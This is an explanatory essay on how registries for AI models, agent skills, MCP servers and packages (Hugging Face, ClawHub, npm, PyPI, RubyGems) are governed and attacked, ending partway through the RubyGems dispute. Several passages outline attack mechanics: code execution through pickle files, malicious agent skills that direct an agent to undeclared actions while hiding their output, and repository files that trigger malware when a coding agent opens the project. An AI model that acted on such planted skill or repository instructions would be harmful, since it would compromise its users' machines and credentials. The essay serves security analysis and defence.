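# Who should run the registries for AI tools, plugins and model weights

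## What a registry does and what its operator controls

A registry is a central catalogue where people publish software under a name and others find and install it. Programmers have used registries for decades, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. AI now has its own registries. Hugging Face, the best known, holds about two million models. ClawHub carries add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026, and the MCP Registry lists tools that AI applications can call. A registry's operator is the company, foundation or group that runs it and can admit, rank or remove entries.

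Hugging Face is a model hub, a registry that stores model files. These files mostly hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ClawHub stores agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and use the internet. The MCP Registry is a metadata registry, which stores descriptions of tools and links to them, while the files or services sit elsewhere. Its entries describe MCP servers, programs that offer tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that before the protocol appeared in November 2024, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. With the protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

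### A model, from upload to use

Suppose a researcher has trained a small language model and wants to share it. She opens an account with Hugging Face, and a single command, push_to_hub, uploads the files and creates a repository under her namespace, the part of the repository's name that shows who may publish there. In facebook/bart-large-xsum, an example from Hugging Face's *Uploading models*, the namespace is "facebook", and every member of that organisation can contribute. Up to this point, only Hugging Face could have stopped a harmful upload, by refusing the account or the name. It could hardly inspect each model by hand, because thousands arrive every day. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes manual review as impractical.

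A scanner, an automated check that marks entries as suspicious or clean, does the first inspection. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, one runs over every file each time a publisher saves a change. If it marks a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning and the company advises the owner to delete the file. This does not block the file, which can stay where it is until somebody acts. For the first few minutes, a file may also have no verdict.

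Other users can now find the model by searching for its name or filtering by task or language. They can also read its model card, which Hugging Face provides so that publishers can describe a model's limitations and biases. The publisher writes the card, so a dishonest publisher can describe the model however she likes. Hugging Face could protect users at this stage by ranking a doubtful model lower in search results or removing it from them.

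Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes a function, from_pretrained(), that lets a user download a model's files and load them into memory with one line of code. Hugging Face could refuse to serve the files, and an employer could restrict its staff to approved models. Both controls apply before the files are loaded, which is the dangerous step because some model files can run code as they open.

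One way this happens is through pickle, a Python format traditionally used to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. One kind of instruction imports a function, and another, REDUCE, calls it with an argument that the file supplies. An attacker can therefore import Python's exec function and supply a string of code, which then runs on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a worked example and describes the company's countermeasure, a scanner that reads the instructions without carrying them out and lists the imports beside each file. The newer safetensors format is safer, and from_pretrained() uses it whenever the publisher has provided it.

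Publishers also ship code with models openly, often for good reason. Early neural networks used standard layers, so a configuration file was enough to describe them. Many recent models have custom parts, so the publisher has to ship Python code with the weights. When a user sets the option trust_remote_code=True, the loading library downloads that code and runs it with the user's privileges. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model from a Chinese developer. A user who refused to run any such code would have to do without some legitimate models.

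By this point Hugging Face can do little. The maintainers of the loading library can choose safer defaults, and the user can leave the option off or open the model on an isolated machine. If both fail, someone has to notice and report the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found one that gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report. The attacker's server ran on Amazon's cloud, so it had to be reported separately.

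### A skill, from upload to use

ClawHub requires publishers to sign in with an account at least one week old on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The publish command uploads a folder built around one text file, SKILL.md. ClawHub then creates a record with an owner, a short name, the files, a version number and a scan status. Published versions cannot be changed, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, so publishers must release a new version to make a correction.

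The registry runs automated checks on each release to stop bad skills, and a release that fails may disappear from search and become unavailable to install. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, any signed-in user can also report an entry, and moderators can hide it or ban the account.

A user who wants help with appointments searches for "calendar", picks a result and installs it with a second command. After that, the language model helps decide which installed skills to use. Li and colleagues describe three stages, starting when the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its standing instructions at start-up. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md. If that file refers to other files or scripts, the agent opens or runs them, but it receives only the output of a script. Researchers at the security firm Cato Networks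 demonstrated the risk with a skill advertised as a GIF converter, which downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

The maker of the agent software has the most influence at this last step. A skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's Claude API, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it runs with the user's full privileges unless the user turns isolation on. The user approves a skill once, at installation. Nothing in the skill standard ties that approval to the text the user saw, so it also covers later sessions and later changes to the skill.

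Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers involve more operators. The protocol's maintainers verify that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name, but they leave code scanning to package registries such as npm, which usually host the program itself, and to the marketplaces that copy the listings. A harmful server could therefore get past all three operators if each assumed that another had checked the code.

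### Why skills and models are hard to check

An ordinary software package is code, so a reviewer can trace which files it opens and which addresses it contacts, even if the work is slow and attackers hide their tracks. A reviewer can't do this with prose instructions, because an agent interprets them afresh for each request. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that identical text can also carry different capabilities on different machines.

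Li and colleagues distinguish all the actions available to an agent, such as reading files, making network connections and starting programs, from the actions that a skill declares. The skill standard does not require the declaration to be complete or the agent software to enforce it. An installed skill can therefore direct the agent to take any available action, including those the skill never declared. To spot a malicious instruction, a reviewer would need to know exactly what the skill is supposed to do, and a short description is too vague for that. The text may also contain no malicious instruction when it is reviewed, only a web address whose contents the attacker changes later.

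A system can be designed to avoid this problem, but the design has drawbacks. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, had to declare their operations in a fixed format, ran on their providers' own servers and went through review before publication. They were also laborious to write and could not express complicated procedures. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024.

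A scanner can examine the code that comes with a model much as it would any other code, but the weights may be billions of numbers, and there is no reliable way to determine from them everything the model will do.

The scanners have performed poorly on skills so far. ClawHub shows results from three scanners, and Xiong and Zhang found that these disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. Two annotators judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners' sensitivity (the share of problematic skills that a scanner flags) ranged from 21.67% to 61.06% when measured against the annotators' judgements. These estimates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, not to all of ClawHub, and "problematic" meant worth a human's attention, not necessarily malicious.

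Scanners also seem to raise many false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces' own scanners flagged between 6.0% of skills, at SkillsDirectory, and 46.8%, at ClawHub. The researchers then checked 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with the GitHub project around it to see whether the project explained the skill's behaviour. Only 15 pairings, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That figure may be too low, since a careful attacker can write a project to match the skill. Still, an operator that deleted everything its scanner flagged would probably delete mostly honest work.

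### The operator's five powers

An operator assigns names, admits publishers, ranks results, removes entries and sees usage data.

Users attach reputations to names, so a user who trusts "facebook" on Hugging Face is trusting whoever Hugging Face allows to publish under that name. The MCP Registry relies on outside proof of ownership, so only the owner of example.com can use names that begin with com.example. ClawHub's staff settle disputes themselves, and under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* they can reserve, transfer, rename or hide a namespace. A marketplace that only links to files hosted elsewhere has less control. Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace indexes still linked 121 skills to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over.

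Most registries are lax about who can publish. Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity, and requiring accounts to be a week old delays a patient attacker by only a week. Stricter checks would keep out more attackers, but also many of the hobbyists who supply much of what these registries list.

A high ranking is valuable because downloads are so uneven. On ClawHub, the top tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. Attackers therefore use automated accounts to inflate download counts and post good reviews. In one campaign in early 2026, a malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. The operator chooses which signals, such as downloads and reviews, count towards the ranking, and so how much a fake download can raise a skill's position.

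Takedown is the removal or disabling of an entry by the operator. OpenClaw reserves the right to hide or delete a listing, block its installation, revoke the publisher's access tokens and ban repeat offenders. The MCP Registry's maintainers intervene much less, removing only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy. The effect of a takedown also depends on where the files are stored. ClawHub hosts its skills, whereas Skills.sh, another marketplace, indexes repositories on GitHub, so its operator can delist a skill but cannot delete it. Nobody can recall copies already made. Li and colleagues note that after a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations, the hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of notification, but copies survived on mirror sites and users' machines.

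Control over usage data is the least visible of the five powers. Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers as it delivers files, according to its *Models Download Stats*, and offers organisations on paid plans a detailed breakdown called *Publisher Analytics*. ClawHub gets its installation data from users' machines, but only if users are logged in and have not switched reporting off, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*. Outsiders see only what the operator chooses to publish, and the operator can later withdraw it. Xiong and Zhang lost access to ClawHub's public Git history and the text of its comments during their study.

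### Kinds of operator, and four questions

Very different bodies hold these powers. Hugging Face is a company, while the nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. Some model developers keep catalogues for their own products, as OpenAI did with plugins and Anthropic does with its *MCP Subregistry Server*. A consortium backs the MCP Registry, and its members include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, a small company in the field. In its launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project credited much of the early work to people from PulseMCP and the payments company Block. Peer-to-peer networks, in which users copy files directly from one another's machines, have no operator, so nobody can ban a publisher or withdraw a file for everyone.

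It helps to compare registries by who makes decisions and how removal works. Who decides depends partly on written rules and partly on who holds administrator access. For removal, the main questions are who can request it, how quickly it happens, and whether a publisher can appeal. ClawHub, for instance, has an appeal form for banned accounts and can lift a hold when a scanner proves wrong.

Operators tend to leave responsibility for harm with users, though a court might not accept that. Hugging Face tells users in its guidance on pickle files that checking is "your responsibility as a user", and OpenClaw does not maintain or patch the skills that other people publish on ClawHub.

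The effects of an operator's failure, whether through an outage, a break-in, a sale or bankruptcy, depend a good deal on what the registry stores. The MCP Registry stores listings, which marketplaces copy perhaps once an hour, so if it went down for a day they could carry on with stale entries. Hugging Face stores the model files themselves. If it went down, people could keep using models they had already downloaded, but anyone who needed another would have to find someone with a copy.

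## Incidents at npm and PyPI

npm and PyPI are older than any AI registry, and AI software depends on both. Many MCP servers reach their users as npm or PyPI packages, and programs that call language models usually install libraries from one or the other. The two registries do much the same job under different owners. A start-up called npm, Inc. ran npm until Microsoft's GitHub bought it in 2020, while the nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. If the type of owner affects how well a registry copes with trouble, these two ought to show it.

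### The left-pad affair

In early 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu had an npm package called "kik". Kik, a company with a messaging app of that name, wanted the name for itself. They could not agree by email, so Kik asked npm to decide. npm's policy for such disputes aimed to give users the package they expected. In its post-mortem, npm reasoned that many people who typed "npm install kik" would expect something from the app, which had over 200 million users. It awarded the name to the company and called this an editorial choice, not a ruling on trademark law.

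The transfer alone would have broken nothing, because under the policy Koçulu's existing versions would have stayed available and Kik would have published its code under a new version number. But Koçulu believed that npm had bent its rules for a company that had threatened him, and he asked npm to remove everything he had published. Koçulu (2024), in *left-pad*, recalled that npm sent him a script to do this. npm complained that he gave no warning to the developers who relied on his code. If both accounts are true, npm could have warned those developers itself.

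Koçulu ran the script on 22 March, and 273 packages disappeared. One of them was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the front of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. Most people who needed left-pad had never heard of it. The programming tools Babel and Atom, for example, used a package called line-numbers, which used left-pad. Shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time, hundreds of npm installations a minute began to fail. Koçulu says he couldn't have foreseen this, because npm did not show usage figures.

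Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, published an identical left-pad. npm let anyone take over an abandoned name, as long as they didn't reuse the old version numbers. Westland's copy was version 1.0.0, but line-numbers required exactly 0.0.3, so many installations kept failing. After talking to Westland, npm's staff restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup, which they had never done before. They finished at 4:55 pm, about two and a half hours after the trouble began. They didn't need Koçulu's permission, since left-pad's open-source licence allowed anyone to republish it.

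Anyone could also claim the other 272 names. Volunteers quickly did so, in some cases with dummy packages, to keep attackers out. An attacker who claimed one first could have published malware under a name that other projects already depended on.

npm tightened its rules the following week. Publishers could still withdraw a version during its first 24 hours, but after that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other packages. If a publisher removed every version, npm would put a placeholder on the name. In January 2020, npm (2020) let publishers remove older packages without asking, as long as no other public package depended on them, they had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and they had a single owner. Those conditions still stand in npm's current policy, along with a 72-hour window for new packages that nothing else depends on.

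Since the change, the publisher of a popular package can attach a warning to it but cannot withdraw it, while npm can still remove any package. This is probably better for the many people who depend on the package. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, recommends download limits in its guidance on deletion but also warns that people can inflate the counts. Someone who wanted to stop a publisher from withdrawing a little-used package would need only 300 downloads.

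### The Shai-Hulud worm

In the left-pad affair, an author removed code that people wanted. Since September 2025, npm's main problem has been attackers adding malicious code to packages that people already use.

Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads by copying itself. Attackers first took over package maintainers' accounts and published new versions of their packages containing a script that ran during installation. The script searched the machine for passwords and tokens (strings that let a program log in without a person present). If the victim also published packages, the worm used the stolen tokens to infect those too.

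GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September 2025. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that matched the known malware, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. GitHub called the removal immediate but gave no times.

A second wave followed in November. This version could use credentials from one victim against another, disguised infected releases as routine updates and had destructive functions. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) gave no package count for this wave, but warned that attackers can save some of the stolen tokens and start again weeks or months later. Removing infected packages is therefore not enough, because the tokens work until they expire or somebody cancels them.

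GitHub therefore planned to restrict npm publishers to three methods: publishing by hand with two-factor authentication, using tokens that expire after seven days, or using trusted publishing, which leaves no stored publishing token for a thief to find on a developer's laptop. Under trusted publishing, a publisher tells the registry once which code repository and automated release process may publish a package. When that process runs, the service running it, such as GitHub Actions, supplies a signed statement identifying the process. The registry checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential.

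PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, had it by December 2023, but npm did not add it until July 2025. GitHub had meant to let adoption grow at its own pace, but changed its mind after the attacks.

Even then, GitHub moved more slowly than it had planned. In December 2025, its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced the end of npm's oldest type of token, but the newer tokens could last 90 days instead of the planned seven, and publishers could set them to skip two-factor authentication. The same announcement made two-factor authentication the default for new packages but didn't change the settings of existing ones. PyPI had required two-factor authentication for all publishers since the beginning of 2024.

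GitHub said that sudden changes would disrupt publishers' work. That is a fair point at npm's size, since people publish over 30,000 packages there each day, and many rely on automated systems that would stop working if their tokens did. But the delay also gave attackers more time to use the tokens they had stolen.

In May 2026, GitHub introduced staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. In June it began freezing important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, since those are common signs of a takeover. It also announced that version 12 of the npm program would stop running installation scripts unless the user approved them. Staged publishing is optional, so it protects only the packages whose maintainers turn it on. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate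 over Delays versus Signing* (2026) pointed out that most of the other measures change what happens by default.

### LiteLLM and PyPI's quarantine

PyPI's most serious incident of 2026 involved LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week. In March, attackers got a publishing token through Trivy, a security tool they had already compromised, and uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. They also attacked telnyx, a much less popular library for phone calls and messages.

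PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first report of the malicious LiteLLM versions arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI's staff quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. The malware was available for 2 hours 32 minutes, and users downloaded it more than 119,000 times. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an outside estimate of 46,996 downloads, but that covered only 46 minutes.

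Quarantine leaves a project in place but stops people from installing it, so PyPI can act on a suspicion and staff can restore the project if the suspicion proves wrong. Deletion would be harder to undo and, as left-pad showed, might itself cause plenty of damage. Anyone can report a project through a feature PyPI added in 2024, and 13 people reported LiteLLM this way. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, and enough of these reports can trigger a quarantine automatically.

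That is what happened with telnyx, but it stayed online longer, for 3 hours 42 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine came 1 hour 57 minutes after that. Automation saved the staff some work, but it still depended on enough people noticing the problem, and fewer people were likely to be looking at telnyx.

The number of downloads also depended on how users had set up their software. PyPI used LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute to calculate that 40–50% of installations during the attack had taken whatever version was newest. A developer can avoid this with a lock file, which records the exact versions to install and a digital fingerprint of each. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the infected versions to be installed.

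PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped both attacks. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, with an exception for security fixes. But if everyone waited, nobody would discover malware by installing it, so researchers and scanners would have to find it within the three days. They often do, but not always. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described a group that had published only eight malicious npm packages since August 2023, and nobody was watching those as closely as LiteLLM.

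Governments may want the records PyPI holds about its publishers. In 2023 the US Department of Justice served the Python Software Foundation with subpoenas for data about several PyPI users. The foundation took legal advice, handed over the data and then told the public. It also began to review how much data it needed to keep. A nonprofit has to obey a valid subpoena just as a company does, so it can best protect its users by storing less data about them.

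### ChainDrop and the limits of trusted publishing

The largest npm attack of 2026 began on 4 August, when someone took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. The attacker added malware to the project's code and started its normal release process. keyv used trusted publishing, so npm checked that the release came from the right repository and the right process. The malicious release met both conditions, so npm accepted it.

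The release also carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of which code went into a package and where it was built. In an earlier attack that year, on the popular package axios, the lack of such a record had revealed the attack. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) explains that the record did not help here because it shows which code someone built, but not whether the maintainer agreed to it.

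From there the malware, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, spread by itself to 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under four hours. Most of these were published with stolen npm tokens rather than through trusted publishing. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) found that the worm looked specifically for tokens that could skip two-factor authentication. Four days before the attack, GitHub had stopped such tokens from changing account settings or adding maintainers (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). The worm used them to publish packages, which GitHub still allowed and planned to block only in about January 2027.

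*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the packages' usual traffic, not the number of people who installed an infected version, so headlines like this can make the attack sound even bigger than it was. The infected version of keyv was 6.0.0, which a project set to accept only version 5 would not have installed automatically. The infected version of flat-cache, which has nearly as many downloads as keyv, was a minor update, so projects set to accept minor updates could have installed it automatically.

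npm's staff began removing packages at 10:39 UTC, about 20 minutes after the first public alarm. They had replaced keyv with a safe version by around 11:15, roughly 1 hour 40 minutes after its release. The long tail took longer. At 18:10 npm was still serving infected versions of two packages, one of them an AI development kit from the photo-editing company Picsart. Some infections were beyond npm's reach altogether. The attacker had also added files to the keyv repository that ran the malware when a developer opened the project in a common code editor or started a session there with Claude Code, so a developer could catch the worm without installing anything from npm.

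GitHub had just announced another defence in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Under the new system, npm scans each new package before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes. It may then release the package, block it or hold it for a person to check. Previously, npm also scanned every version, but a person had to confirm each detection before npm acted. GitHub justified this by noting that, with 30,000 packages a day, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would hold up hundreds of legitimate releases.

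In September, the new scan missed four packages carrying a worm identical to one from an attack in May, which security companies had already described in detail. In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) reported that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, thinks a scanner can't catch everything but should catch a file whose fingerprint is public. That is a reasonable standard, because matching a known file takes no judgement about what the code is for, unlike most of the problems in scanning skills.

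LiteLLM's maintainers adopted trusted publishing after March, but in October attackers released another malicious version, 1.107.0, on PyPI. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step adds little if one theft lets an attacker do both. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft of credentials to a Python start-up hook, which runs code whenever Python starts, even if the user never opens LiteLLM.

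The next victim was Microsoft. In November, attackers took over its official PyPI package for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). They published two malicious versions within 33 minutes, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, and tried to steal credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub Actions. Microsoft lost control of the package even though it owns npm and employs many security staff.

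### Who pays for the registries

On 23 September 2025, nine days after GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a group of registry operators and their supporters published an open letter, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They argued that nearly all modern software depends on public registries. GitHub did not sign the letter, but the signatories included the Python Software Foundation, the Rust Foundation and Sonatype, which runs Maven Central for Java.

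Sonatype had reason to sign even though it is a business. Its *From Abuse to Alignment* reported that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the use of Maven Central. Downloads are free, so the heaviest users have little reason to cut back, for instance by keeping their own copies. Running a public registry can be a burden for a company as well as a foundation. npm's position is easier mainly because its owner is so large.

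The pressure has grown since. In May 2026, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* attributed part of the increase to AI coding agents and stressed how much of the work falls to small staffs and volunteers. PyPI, for example, gets 700 to 800 new projects every day, and its incident report names two security specialists, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson. Their salaries depend on support from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that has paid for security staff at registries since 2022. Alpha-Omega endorsed the open letter and wants registries to become financially self-sustaining. If its support ended, PyPI would have to find the money elsewhere or lose much of the expertise it relied on in March.

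The Python Software Foundation also withdrew an application for a US National Science Foundation grant in 2025. The grant would have paid for tools to check every upload to PyPI automatically, so that staff would not have to wait for reports. Its terms would have barred the foundation from promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in any of its work, and would have let the government reclaim money it had already paid. A nonprofit with a mission has good reason to refuse such terms, and a small one could hardly risk having to repay the money. But PyPI lost possible funding for much the same kind of scanning that GitHub brought to npm the next year.

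### Whether the owner makes the difference

The best-documented attacks of 2026 can be roughly compared by speed. For npm, "first alarm" means the first public alarm, because some security firms had noticed the releases earlier.

| Package | Registry | First alarm after release | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM (March) | PyPI | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | PyPI | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min |
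| keyv | npm | about 43 min | about 1 h 40 min |
| Picsart's AI development kit | npm | alarm already public | more than 7 h |

npm was faster with keyv than PyPI was with LiteLLM, but four packages are far too few to credit this to Microsoft. The differences within each registry are larger than the difference between those two packages. What seems to matter most is how many people are watching. keyv and LiteLLM are so popular that somebody noticed quickly, while less popular packages waited longer at both registries. npm's staff were also dealing with hundreds of infected packages at once.

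Staffing matters too, because someone has to act on each report, and PyPI has few people to do it. PyPI relied heavily on outside researchers and on reports from users to keep pace. It is harder to tell whether more money would have helped either registry respond faster. GitHub's accounts of the attacks don't include npm's security staffing or spending. Money clearly helps to build tools such as a scanner for every upload, but npm's scanner let through a worm that researchers had known about for months.

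PyPI did better at prevention, despite having less money. It offered trusted publishing more than two years before npm and required two-factor authentication while npm still left it optional for many publishers. Both measures inconvenience publishers, and PyPI's operators were willing to impose that inconvenience sooner. npm's size may excuse some of its delay, but ChainDrop showed that the delay did harm.

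The type of owner explains little about how fast these registries removed malware. It may matter more for what each registry depends on. GitHub owns npm, hosts the code for many of its packages and runs the automated processes that publish them. This lets GitHub fix weaknesses at several stages, as it did in 2026. But it also means that an attacker with one stolen GitHub account can sometimes change a project's code, build a release and publish it, as happened with keyv. PyPI faces the same danger, although it has a different owner. It also accepts trusted publishing from GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, but when a project publishes through GitHub, PyPI relies on GitHub to verify who is publishing. Requiring several people to sign each release with separate keys would reduce that dependence, provided that one stolen account could not give an attacker all the keys.

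## The 2025 dispute over control of RubyGems

In September 2025, it became unclear who was in charge of RubyGems.org, the main registry for the Ruby programming language, whereas control of npm and PyPI had been clear throughout the attacks on them. Ruby Central, a nonprofit founded in 2001 to organise conferences, describes RubyGems.org as a community-run service that it oversees. It had helped pay for hosting from the start, while programmers, mostly volunteers, wrote the software and kept the service running. The two groups disputed which of them was entitled to control it.

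Ruby programmers call their packages gems and install them with two client programs, RubyGems and Bundler, which run on the user's computer. The RubyGems client shares its name with the registry but is separate software. In 2015 André Arko, a long-time maintainer of Bundler, founded a second nonprofit, Ruby Together, to pay people to work on these clients. It merged with Ruby Central in 2021. In *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) found nothing in the merger agreement that gave Ruby Central control of either client.

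### Four things to control

The service consists of the servers and database behind RubyGems.org. The clients' source code is open, so anyone may copy it, but whoever controls the official version decides which changes reach users. The names include the domain rubygems.org and any trademark in "Bundler". The administrator accounts, at GitHub, Amazon's cloud service and elsewhere, let people change everything else.

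A different body could hold each of these, but at RubyGems the GitHub account tied them together. According to Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026), members of one GitHub team could put new code on the live service. Members of another could open its administration panel, where they could change a gem's owners, withdraw gems, reset publishers' credentials and run any query on the database. Whoever controlled the account that held the maintainers' code therefore also had power over Ruby Central's servers, and Ruby Central couldn't fully control its own service without controlling that account.

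In the summer of 2025, five people, including Arko, had administrator rights on GitHub. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, was not one of them, so he had to ask one of the five whenever he wanted to remove somebody. Evan Phoenix had represented Ruby Central among the administrators until Arko removed him in February 2025.

### The removals

Arko resigned from a paid advisory role at Ruby Central in June 2025 to protest its choice of conference speaker. He kept his paid on-call work and said he would keep contributing to the projects. In August he released rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. He built it with Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, who was about to leave his job. Arko had also offered to do his on-call work, which cost about $48,000 a year, in exchange for the registry's access logs. Ruby Central objected that the logs contained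 personal information. Arko said he wanted only company-level data.

On 9 September Haught asked Hiroshi Shibata, another administrator, to change who had access. Shibata removed Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde, as administrators of the top-level GitHub account and added Haught. Ellen Dash, another maintainer, later wrote that Shibata had removed everyone else. But the access logs in Ruby Central's report show three removals, and the three people removed could still edit the code and update the live service. Outsiders can't check either version, because GitHub doesn't show them who holds which role.

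Emde responded by drafting rules under which existing administrators would keep their rights, and removing one for any reason except inactivity would take a vote. On 16 September Shibata restored everyone's access at Ruby Central's request, and in return Ruby Central asked the three not to remove Shibata or Haught. At a video meeting on 17 September, four maintainers said that no Ruby Central employee should keep access to the GitHub organisation. The next day Ruby Central's board decided to take away Arko's and Giddins's access to the live service and, temporarily, their right to change the code.

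Haught then removed four people from the top-level account, apparently expecting to reduce their rights, but GitHub cut them off from every team and repository beneath it. Each could regain access only by accepting a new invitation. The four included David Rodríguez, Bundler's top contributor, whom Ruby Central had meant to keep. Haught apologised the same day. A colleague invited Emde back, but Shibata cancelled the invitation 14 minutes later. Rodríguez declined his invitation. Dash, who also lost her access, published her account of the affair on 19 September and called it "a hostile takeover".

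### The case for each side

Ruby Central argued that it had to control the service because it was answerable for it. In *Our Stewardship*, it said that this duty required "a single, accountable stewardship model from codebase to production". Access had been too loose. During the removals, Ruby Central also took 14 inactive developers off its GitHub teams. None had contributed since 2022, and two had never contributed. Any of those accounts could have been a target for the kind of phishing then hitting npm. Ruby Central also had no legal agreement with some of the people who could reach its users' data. If one of them had misused that data, the victims would probably have blamed Ruby Central.

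This is a strong argument for controlling the servers but a much weaker one for taking over the clients. RubyGems and Bundler had contributor policies in writing, and Brockmeier found no sign that the maintainers had ever agreed to hand over authority. At the meeting on 17 September, the maintainers offered an alternative: Ruby Central could copy the code it needed and run the service from its own account. Ruby Central's committee wanted a similar separation. One member wrote that Arko could stay on as a contributor as long as he did not own the account. The two sides were therefore close to agreeing on a technical solution, but Ruby Central took control first and left the separation for later.

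Ruby Central had a reason to hurry. According to its report, Arko had said he would find someone to restore his rights with or without its approval, and Haught feared being locked out himself. But that fear could justify only a short emergency freeze with an end date. Ruby Central called its control temporary in its announcement, *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025). More than five weeks later, Arko wrote in *We want to move Ruby forward* (2025) that Ruby Central had not reversed any of the changes.

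The maintainers' position also had a weakness, because they wanted only existing administrators to choose new ones. Ruby Central's directors likewise choose new directors themselves, whereas the Python Software Foundation holds elections for its board. Neither the maintainers nor Ruby Central answered to the people who publish and install gems.

### What the sponsors wanted

By June, Ruby Central still had not raised all of the $1.4 million it had budgeted for open-source work in 2025. Then Sidekiq, a company that sells software to Ruby developers, withdrew $250,000, nearly a fifth of that budget, over the same speaker who had prompted Arko's resignation. This left Ruby Central more dependent on its other large corporate sponsor, the e-commerce company Shopify.

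In *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*, Drapper reported that Shopify had demanded control of the code. Drapper had spoken to about a dozen people involved, but the claim that funding depended on removing particular maintainers came from an anonymous source. Rodríguez also said Ruby Central had told him it would remove his colleagues to keep Shopify's money. Ruby Central denied that any funding depended on its actions. Jean Boussier, a former Shopify employee, said two ex-colleagues had assured him that the company made no such threat.

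The most telling evidence came from Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, who wrote that the board had less than 24 hours to put controls in place or lose funding. This is hard to reconcile with the official denial, though Dumlao did not name the sponsor or say that it had asked for anyone's removal. Ruby Central's report shows that by 26 August Haught was already planning to remove Arko, more than a week before the conference at which the sponsor supposedly made its offer. Most likely, Ruby Central already wanted Arko out and a funder's deadline made it act hastily. No one has proven that Shopify asked for more than better security.

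### The leftover credentials

On 18 September Haught emailed Arko to say that Arko no longer had access to the live service. But Arko could still use the service's root account on Amazon's cloud, the most powerful type of account, which can change or delete anything a customer runs there. RubyGems.org's operators kept the root credentials in a shared password manager, and Ruby Central had neither changed the credentials nor removed Arko from the manager. Arko told Haught about this on 30 September in an email he has since published (Arko, 2025).

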